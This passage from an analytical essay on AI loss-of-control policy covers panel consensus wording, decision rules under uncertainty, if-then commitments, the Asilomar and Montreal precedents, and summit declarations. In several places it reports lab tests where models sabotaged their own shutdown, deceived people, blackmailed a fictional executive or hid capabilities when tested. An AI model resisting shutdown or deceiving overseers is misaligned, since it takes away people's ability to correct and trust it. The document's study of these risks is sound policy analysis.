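It would also need a shared standard for evidence. The authors would have to decide how many teams must repeat an experiment before they call the evidence robust, whether an incident in a simulated office counts as much as a real one, and how much to discount a result when the model had detected signs of a test. Researchers disagree on all of these.

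The hardest requirement to meet is having a basis for calculating a likelihood. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records and can check their models against the past. No such record exists for a society-wide loss of control over AI. For such cases, where a process is poorly understood or can't be measured, the IPCC's guidance is that authors should not assign a level of confidence and should report only how much evidence there is and how far experts agree.

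A panel that followed this rule would probably find robust evidence and high agreement that some models interfere with their own shutdown in some laboratory tests. It might find limited evidence and low agreement that they do so because they have lasting goals of their own. A prediction of permanent loss of control by 2050 would get the same low rating and no probability. This is close to "varies greatly", but it would at least separate the parts of the argument that experts accept from the parts they don't.

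Using the IPCC's likelihood terms for AI risks could mislead people by making very different estimates sound alike. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would be "exceptionally unlikely", and the 25% from the AI safety summit would be "unlikely". These groups were asked about somewhat different outcomes, but they plainly disagree about how urgent the problem is.

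The IPCC faced a similar problem with sea levels. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The upper figure was not a worst case, because the range left out the full effects of changes in ice-sheet flow, on which too little research existed. In 2021 the IPCC handled this better by giving a likely range and adding that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. An AI panel could write about loss of control in much the same way, naming the severe outcome and explaining why nobody can put a reliable number on it.

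### One chair for two panels

Critics of the two AI bodies can point out that Bengio, who also signed the 2023 extinction statement, leads both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the February report and sit on the UN panel. The panel also cites that report repeatedly, including in its own account of the risks from misaligned AI. By Miller's test, the two reports therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other.

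The panels' reports reflect more than Bengio's opinions. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the February report and Kapoor was one of its writers, although they are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and has 38 other colleagues to persuade. The agreed text is also milder than some of its leaders' statements. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa calls the risks "to our species" too high, but the report doesn't mention human extinction. The other members evidently limit what the co-chairs can say in the panel's name.

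Chairs can still influence which subjects a panel takes up first. In July, the UN panel's examples of future briefs included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but its first brief was about loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose that case. The panel had said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose. The Hugging Face breach was certainly pressing, but so were the deaths linked to chatbots that the panel had described in July. The panel has not explained in either text how it chooses between such subjects.

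Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when the company's oversight had failed. The objection is partly fair. The panel calls the way companies train agents the graver concern, but it also writes that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, and it points to aviation and medicine as fields that learned to manage dangerous systems. An agent can break its rules while the company running it is careless, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. It still matters because a government that blames the model may fund alignment research, while one that blames the company may change liability law.

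Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, also criticizes the panel's July report for defining AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build and train them. Salvaggio thinks this attempt at neutrality is political because it hides who is responsible. The definition does leave people out, but elsewhere the panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities.

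The journalist Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Members must disclose their interests, but this helps outsiders only if they can read the disclosures. By Miller's standard, such ties make the members' agreement weaker evidence.

### What consensus wording leaves out

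The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. It does this for the economy, reporting forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. But it reports no disagreement about loss of control, and doesn't include it among its examples of areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. A reader could easily think that experts agree about the risk, although the February report had found that they differ greatly.

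The panel has also described its agreement in two ways. Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the disclaimer, though, the text represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point. (The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous".) The difference matters because a text that all 40 members accept would probably be far shorter than one that nearly all accept.

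If Ressa is right, the report may understate how worried many members are, but the disclaimer suggests that some members may think particular sentences go too far. Outsiders can't tell which sentences those are, or whether the members who object are more or less worried than the others. Miller's example of the geneticists who hid their disagreement about radiation shows why this matters, though there is no evidence that the UN panel deliberately hid anything.

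Bengio and colleagues do better, because they tell readers that experts disagree and roughly why. They cite six works for the view that outcomes as bad as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible, but the citations don't show how many experts hold each view. Both bodies could easily fix this by asking their members to rate each main finding anonymously and publishing the results. A count such as "thirty-one agree, six disagree and three are unsure" would be less impressive than "broad consensus" but much more useful. The IPCC's procedures already allow governments to have their differing views recorded.

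### Reports that age within months

A full round of IPCC reports takes about six years. An AI assessment that took that long would describe systems hardly anyone still used, and even these faster assessments go out of date quickly. Ressa said at the July launch that the panel's figures from May already felt old. Later that month, the tests at the UK AI Security Institute produced a case of sustained deception outside the laboratory, whereas Bengio and colleagues had found such behaviour mostly in controlled experiments.

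The point that loss of control depends on capability, propensity and deployment environment was as useful in September as in February, and the UN panel used nearly the same three conditions to analyse the Hugging Face breach. Claims in a report about what "current systems" can do become outdated fastest. Panels could help readers check these claims by stating beside each one what observation would overturn it.

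The UN panel's other answer is to publish short briefs between its main reports. The first main report is due in 2027. The panel released the September brief less than twelve weeks after the preliminary report, but as an "advance unedited version". Publishing this quickly leaves outsiders less time to catch mistakes, and a brief about one dramatic incident is probably more likely to contain them than a survey of many studies.

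### Agreement on what to study

A third document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), sets out the results of a two-day meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They agreed on which research problems deserve priority but didn't estimate how likely loss of control is. They describe the result as a scientific consensus on research, not a policy document.

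For loss of control, their priorities include tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and ways to check the oversight that AI companies now partly delegate to other AI systems. A companion report adds ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The contributors put more weight on helping society withstand failures than the 2025 edition did, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

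People with opposite views of the danger can sincerely agree on such a list. Researchers who think today's tests exaggerate the risk and those who think the tests miss the worst behaviour both want better tests to prove their case.

Shared interests may also partly explain the agreement. Casper and Mindermann write that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what is learned, benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. This makes it a sensible starting point for rival countries and companies, but signing up is therefore weak evidence of how worried they are. The group also overlaps with the other two. Bengio and three of the February report's senior advisers sit on the 14-member steering committee, and Casper and Mindermann both worked on that report.

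The list is more useful to someone who funds research than to someone deciding whether to restrict an AI system. Even a funder would still have to choose among areas, because the policy note covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control without ranking them.

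## Arguments for acting, or waiting, without a consensus

A government that must decide this year whether to restrict an AI system can't wait for scientists to finish the research they agreed on in Singapore. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some early rules show the danger of acting early because they apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question. Waiting is dangerous with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall them if evidence of a danger emerges after their release.

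The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term but mentions only the risk of acting too late, which makes the dilemma sound like a reason to hurry. The fuller version also includes the risk of acting too early, and choosing between the two risks requires a rule for making decisions under uncertainty.

### Comparing costs and benefits

The most familiar rule is to adopt a measure when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. It assumes that people can put a probability on the danger, that they can measure the harm and the cost of preventing it on one scale, and that a 10% chance of losing 50 units is as bad as losing 5 units for certain.

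Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would avert 50 units of harm if the danger is real. If that danger has probability *p*, the expected net benefit is 50*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 2%.

The estimates in earlier sections fall on both sides of that line. The superforecasters of 2022 gave about 0.4%, the median AI researcher in 2023 gave 5%, and the concerned forecasters were at 20% after their long debate. They were asked about somewhat different outcomes, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The measure has an expected net benefit of −0.8 units at 0.4%, +1.5 at 5% and +9 at 20%. It is therefore worth taking at 5% or 20% but not at 0.4%, even though 0.4% and 5% are less than five percentage points apart. Two officials who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 20% may not need to settle that question to make their decision.

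The threshold also depends on how well the measure works and how bad the harm would be. If the measure would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 4%. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 50, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and the measure is worth taking on all three estimates. People who agree on the probability may therefore still disagree about a policy, because they differ on how bad the outcome would be or whether the policy would prevent it.

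### The value of keeping options open

Besides acting now or never acting, governments can wait and learn more. The argument for keeping options open is that we will know more later and can't undo some choices, so it is worth giving something up to avoid those choices until then.

Suppose a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, so that a government that waits pays for the measure only if it is needed. If nothing could go wrong in the meantime, waiting would be the better choice at any probability short of certainty. But suppose that, if the danger is real, there is a chance *r* that the harm becomes irreversible during the year and the measure no longer helps. The expected net benefit of waiting is then 49*p*(1 − *r*), and acting now is better when

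$$p > \frac{1}{1+49r}$$

When *r* is 10%, the threshold for acting now is about 17%. It falls to about 4% when *r* is 50%, and to the original 2% when the harm is sure to become irreversible.

A third choice is a temporary measure. The last column of the table assumes that a pause costing 0.2 units would keep the harm from becoming irreversible during the year of research.

| Probability that the danger is real | Act now | Wait a year (*r* = 10%) | Pause for a year, then decide |
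|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −0.80 | +0.18 | about 0 |
| 5% | +1.50 | +2.21 | +2.25 |
| 20% | +9.00 | +8.82 | +9.60 |

If the only choices are to act or wait, waiting is now better at 0.4% and 5%, and acting is better at 20%. If the pause is also an option, it is the best choice at both 5% and 20%. At 5%, though, it is only slightly better than waiting, and it would stop being worthwhile if it meant a loss of more than about 0.25 units.

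All of this assumes that a year of research is certain to settle the question, which is optimistic. Waiting only adds risk if the research is inconclusive, so someone who puts the probability at 5% should prefer waiting to acting now only if the research has at least a 26% chance of giving an answer.

Regulation can also be hard to undo. A law that ends a line of research may disperse the people who knew how to do it, and agencies rarely seek to be shut down. The case for keeping options open therefore favours only measures with an end date.

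### Precaution, weak and strong

Some people distrust these calculations when the probabilities are guesses, and appeal to the precautionary principle instead. The weak and strong versions of the principle are quite different.

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration sets no minimum level of evidence for acting. Because it covers only cost-effective measures, the calculation still matters, and someone who puts the danger at 0.4% could sign the declaration and reject the measure in the example.

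The strong version shifts the burden of proof. According to the Wingspread Statement, written by scientists, lawyers and campaigners in 1998, people who want to carry on a threatening activity should have to show that it is safe. In the example, this would require the measure at 5%, 0.4% and 0.004%, until developers proved that there was no danger. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* similarly calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe.

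The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions are risky too. A ban on advanced AI might delay a cancer drug, so a principle that forbids risky activities would seem to forbid the ban. A defender could limit the principle to irreversible catastrophes, because a world that gets its cancer drug ten years late suffers a terrible loss but can recover. This reply is reasonable, but someone must then say how likely a catastrophe has to be before the principle applies.

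*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of people developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. Many sceptics could accept that modest premise. But "precautionary measures" covers anything from an emergency telephone line to a worldwide ban. At 1%, the measure in the example would lose half a unit on average, while one with the same benefit and a cost of 0.3 units would be worth having.

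### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard once a model reaches a stated level of capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer must make sure that users can't get that help from the model and that terrorists can't steal the model. If the developer can't yet do both, it must not release the model or even store it.

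People can support such a promise without agreeing on how near the danger is. Those who expect the capability soon think the safeguards will come soon, and those who never expect it think the promise will require little more than some testing. Suppose a warning sign would appear in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 5% of cases where it isn't. Someone who thinks the danger has a 0.4% chance of being real should raise that to about 6% after seeing the sign, which is above the 2% threshold. That person would reject the measure today but could consistently promise to adopt it if the sign appears.

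However, someone who starts at 20% would still be at 5% if the sign didn't appear, because the sign misses a fifth of real dangers, so the promise is not enough for them. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that testing will probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability, and that people who think the risk is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough. Developers can leave a margin by applying the safeguards when a model gets close to the threshold. They can also weaken the promise with an escape clause that releases them if a less careful competitor is about to overtake them.

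If-then commitments suit sudden dangers better than gradual ones. In the passive form of loss of control, for example when a ministry's staff slowly lose the ability to write a budget without AI, there may be no clear point at which to apply the safeguard. The commitments also don't fully fit the active form, because a capability threshold doesn't measure a model's propensity to resist control, and a model that recognises a test may hide its capabilities.

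Anthropic has tried the idea for longer than any other company. In its first policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build stronger safeguards, but that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but few were persuaded when it was unclear whether the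 threshold had been crossed.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies honour the promises they would have made in 2020. They might have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and models have since shown it. The proposal is a good warning about how easily people get used to such behaviour. But "looked like" is broad, and a carefully written promise would probably have specified how often, how severely and in what setting the behaviour had to occur, details that nobody can now reconstruct.

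### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Most of these rules need at least a rough value for *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no one has an estimate that a government should act on. They consider three ways to justify a probability.

The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. There are no past cases of extinction from AI, and they think substitutes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny figure, but that figure would describe today's systems and not the future ones people worry about.

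Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate its probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Forecasters' track records are nearly useless for deciding whose judgement to trust about rare events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never went below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would still take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the difference. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% and is wrong, so a forecaster with only a vague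 idea of the risk has a reason to choose a number at the high end.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people an explanation when they restrict their freedom, and that a guess is not an explanation. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The measure in the example would be worth adopting whatever the value of *p* if it also brought 1 unit of everyday benefit, say by making hospital computers harder to hack. This is good advice where such measures exist, but it doesn't help with a measure that is worthwhile only if the danger is real.

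*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. "Negligible" is also a probability, but a vaguer one that readers interpret differently. In the essay's example, one person puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had just said "very unlikely", so the example still supports the essay's argument for using numbers.

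A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse, as the essay claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable principle of liberal government, but the strong precautionary principle puts the burden on the other side. When there isn't enough evidence, the outcome depends on which side has to produce it.

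Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests separately reporting how much is unknown. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence for a star covers one side in six, the evidence against it covers two, and the other three are unknown. Similarly, an expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance might mean that the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, or might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. Both cases give 25% because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same.

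The expected-cost rule gives the same answer for both experts. But research is worth much more to the second, who still has nearly everything to learn. A government that heard only "25%" wouldn't know whether to pay for more research.

### Who has to produce the evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting the standard of evidence too high favours doing nothing, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Subtle harms are harder to measure than obvious ones, and harms that have never happened leave no data. Nine successful flights of the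 space shuttle Challenger made engineers less attentive to warnings before the tenth ended in disaster.

They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research before anyone acted. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues compare lines from those campaigns with recent statements about AI, and the two are hard to tell apart. But similar wording is weak evidence about AI, because scientists had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer. That made the calls for delay unreasonable in a way that a call for better evidence about loss of control may not be.

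Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It calls the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true for the largest companies, though a small developer could reasonably disagree. Casper and colleagues also accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but think this would be fine if the evidence persuaded people.

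The researchers Casper and colleagues criticise have ended up quite close to this position. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complained that the proposals were vague and that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to industry. In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group gave more specific advice and listed their outside interests. They acknowledged that companies had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also takes this middle position, counting simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside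 harms that have already occurred.

In the earlier example, with *r* at 10%, suppose a disclosure rule raises the chance that a year of research settles the question from 20% to 60%. The rule would be worth about 0.32 units to someone at 5% and 0.07 to someone at 0.4%, so both should accept it if its burden is 0.05 units. Someone at 20% would still rather act now than wait for the results. Sceptics and moderates can therefore both support rules that produce evidence, but people who are already very worried will see them as an addition to restrictions, not a substitute.

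### Recombinant DNA, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend the kinds of experiment that worried them most, though they acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any harm.

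About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They knew that the technique worked and that laboratory staff sometimes caught infections from their samples, but not whether altered bacteria could survive outside a laboratory or make anyone ill. They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to postpone a few of the most worrying ones. The precautions included using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

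Nobody at Asilomar had a usable probability of harm, so the expected-cost rule could have given only rough guidance. The strong precautionary principle would have required proof of safety, which scientists could get only by doing some of the experiments. The scientists did something close to the table's option of pausing when a delay does little harm, and then adopted a set of if-then rules. It also helped that the rules were easy to loosen.

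AI differs from genetic engineering in 1975 in ways that weaken the comparison. The people who could do the work then were a fairly small group, mostly in universities and dependent on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. AI companies instead get their money from investors and customers. Biologists could also test their main fear directly, by giving altered bacteria to mice, whereas results from tests on today's AI models may not apply to much more capable ones. The scientists at Asilomar largely set aside deliberate misuse, but AI policy has to address it.

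### The ozone layer, 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had detected the damage. Casper and colleagues argue for acting on predictions by quoting two historians who say that early ozone research "involved predicting damage before it was detected".

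That describes the 1970s well but the Montreal Protocol less well. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted. When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, they knew about the hole, but its cause was still in dispute. Research flights over Antarctica that month provided strong evidence that CFCs were responsible, but the results became public about two weeks after the signing. The negotiators acted on a well-supported mechanism and an observed loss of ozone, without proof that the mechanism had caused the loss.

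Governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Because these gases last for decades in the atmosphere, every year of delay added damage that nobody could quickly undo, which corresponds to a high *r* in the example. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990, with better evidence, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. The treaty, whose preamble mentions "precautionary measures", is a good case for the weak precautionary principle and for taking a first step that governments could strengthen later.

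Loss of control of AI has so far had no equivalent of the ozone hole. Some models have resisted shutdown or deceived people, but researchers disagree about whether this is an early stage of the feared harm or a different problem. Instruments can measure ozone, but no measure exists for how close the world is to losing control of AI. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. A government that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute, and it might fear that a rival would keep the technology and gain a decisive military advantage, which few people feared about CFCs in 1987.

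The decisions at Asilomar and Montreal turned out fairly well, which is partly why people still cite them. Anyone who looks only at those two will probably overestimate how often early action succeeds. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and investigators later linked the vaccine to a small number of cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. The decision may still have been reasonable given what officials knew that spring.

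## Agreed norms for present harms, and why loss of control is handled apart

Governments have agreed on much about the AI that people already use, but they have not settled how to act on a harm that has never happened. An *agreed norm* is a standard for AI already in use that many governments have endorsed, for instance that it should not discriminate, that it should respect privacy, or that people should be able to challenge its decisions about them. A norm need not be law, and a government can endorse one and then ignore it. Loss of control has appeared mostly in separate documents from these norms, especially the declarations of the first two AI summits.

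### The main texts

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, but a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the recommendation. UNESCO (2021), the UN agency for education, science and culture, followed with a much longer recommendation on AI ethics. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) began as an American draft, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Later that year the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first legally binding treaty on AI for signature.

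| Text | Force | What states agree to do | Closest provision to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Not binding | Promote five principles, which cover fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability | People can override, repair or decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Voluntary | Assess AI's effects on rights, protect personal data, and avoid AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | People decide when to cede control to AI, and keep ultimate responsibility |
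| UN General Assembly, 2024 | Not binding | Narrow digital divides, and stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law | Human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | Have laws or other measures on equality, privacy, transparency and remedies for victims | Oversight suited to the risks, and testing before first use where appropriate |

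None of the four mentions loss of control. The OECD comes closest, with a provision on ensuring that people can override AI systems, which governments rewrote in 2024 to deal with safety concerns. The experiments on shutdown suggest that some models will disable an off switch they can reach, so on a strict reading, providing such a switch isn't enough to comply. The existing provision could therefore cover part of the problem without new text.

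UNESCO's provision is closer to the passive form of loss of control. Its member states agreed that ceding control in limited contexts remains a human decision. That rules out a machine taking control for itself. It helps less with a finance ministry that hands over its budget a little at a time, because each step is a human decision even though nobody ever decides on the overall result.

The Council of Europe's treaty has gaps that matter more for loss of control than for discrimination. It excludes national defence, and states don't have to apply it to their national security work. It also excludes research on AI systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Whether the treaty covers a dangerous experiment inside an AI company may therefore depend on whether anyone recognised the danger beforehand. Where the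 treaty does apply, states are supposed to fit their measures to the severity and probability of the harm. An inspector can estimate both for a biased hiring program, but the estimates in earlier sections of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to 25%.

Governments found it much easier to agree on the other harms, partly because they didn't need to estimate anything. The General Assembly affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, and its members had endorsed most of those rights long before anyone worried about AI. They could agree that an AI system shouldn't discriminate without knowing how many do. Nearly everyone also agrees that people should stay in control of AI, but the dispute is about whether they might lose that control, which endorsing a norm can't settle.

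Norms are also harder to put into practice than to agree on, so the harms these norms address remain unsolved despite the agreement. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union has ratified the treaty, which needs five ratifications to come into force. States can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found dozens of instruments already in use to build ethics and human rights into AI, but these rarely measure real-world outcomes.

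When the General Assembly adopted its resolution, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her example was deepfakes that undermine political debate, but a journalist searching the debate for the word "existential" could easily conclude that governments had discussed extinction.

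### What the summits named and dropped

Governments first jointly acknowledged the problem of controlling AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They wrote that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. New Zealand joined the declaration in 2024.

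The governments covered present harms in the same declaration but used different verbs. On human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, they affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". On the risks from the most advanced models, they called "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of possible responses especially urgent. They also promised policies to keep people safe from these risks, but allowed each country to choose its own. A government that thought loss of control very unlikely could sign the declaration honestly, because its wording, "may" and "potential", doesn't commit anyone to a probability.

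The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 produced two declarations. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which is fairly general. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) is more specific about loss of control than any other summit text. In it, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave deception and unauthorised self-copying as examples. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the statement, but China, which had supported the Bletchley text, did not.

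The third summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, did not have "safety" in its name. About 60 countries, this time including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not name loss of control as a danger. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, apparently for quite different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

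India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and other developing countries, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to how ready their institutions are. The summit's declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, was largely about access, skills and economic growth, and called for secure and trustworthy AI in general terms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke most clearly about control. He said the UN's new scientific panel aimed to make human control "a technical reality -- not a slogan" (AFP, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, 2026).

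The scientists then brought loss of control back to the diplomats. The General Assembly had set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting's listed subjects included human oversight but not loss of control. However, UN News' *'The science is here'* reported that the panel would present its findings to governments there, including that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Presenting a finding to governments does not mean that they endorse it.

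The leaders' language on loss of control became vaguer as the experimental evidence grew. When governments named the problem at the 2023 summit, the case for it rested mainly on theory. By the New Delhi summit, researchers had published the experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown and blackmailed a fictional executive. The hosts' priorities probably explain much of the shift in language, since Britain wanted a summit about safety while France and India were more interested in investment and access. The change in American policy in 2025 must also have mattered. It may be harder to name a specific danger in a text meant for more countries, but with so few summits it is difficult to separate that effect from the others.

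### The same division in the science

A similar separation has happened in the scientific reports. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work.

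Emerging risks are not necessarily speculative, though. Bengio and colleagues say that some are already causing documented harm, and they kept chapters on deepfake fraud, cyberattacks and jobs. They left out harms that they thought weren't specific to frontier AI, but these harms are hard to separate because a new model can be biased in new ways. For example, an AI agent that screens job applicants, checks their social media and rejects most of them without explanation would raise questions about both discrimination and advanced capabilities.

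The UN panel covers both present harms and loss of control in one report, but places loss of control in the part about the future. It describes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs whether or not they were true. A later paragraph, which begins "Looking ahead", discusses catastrophic outcomes and the lack of reliable methods of control. That paragraph also includes present evidence, such as laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

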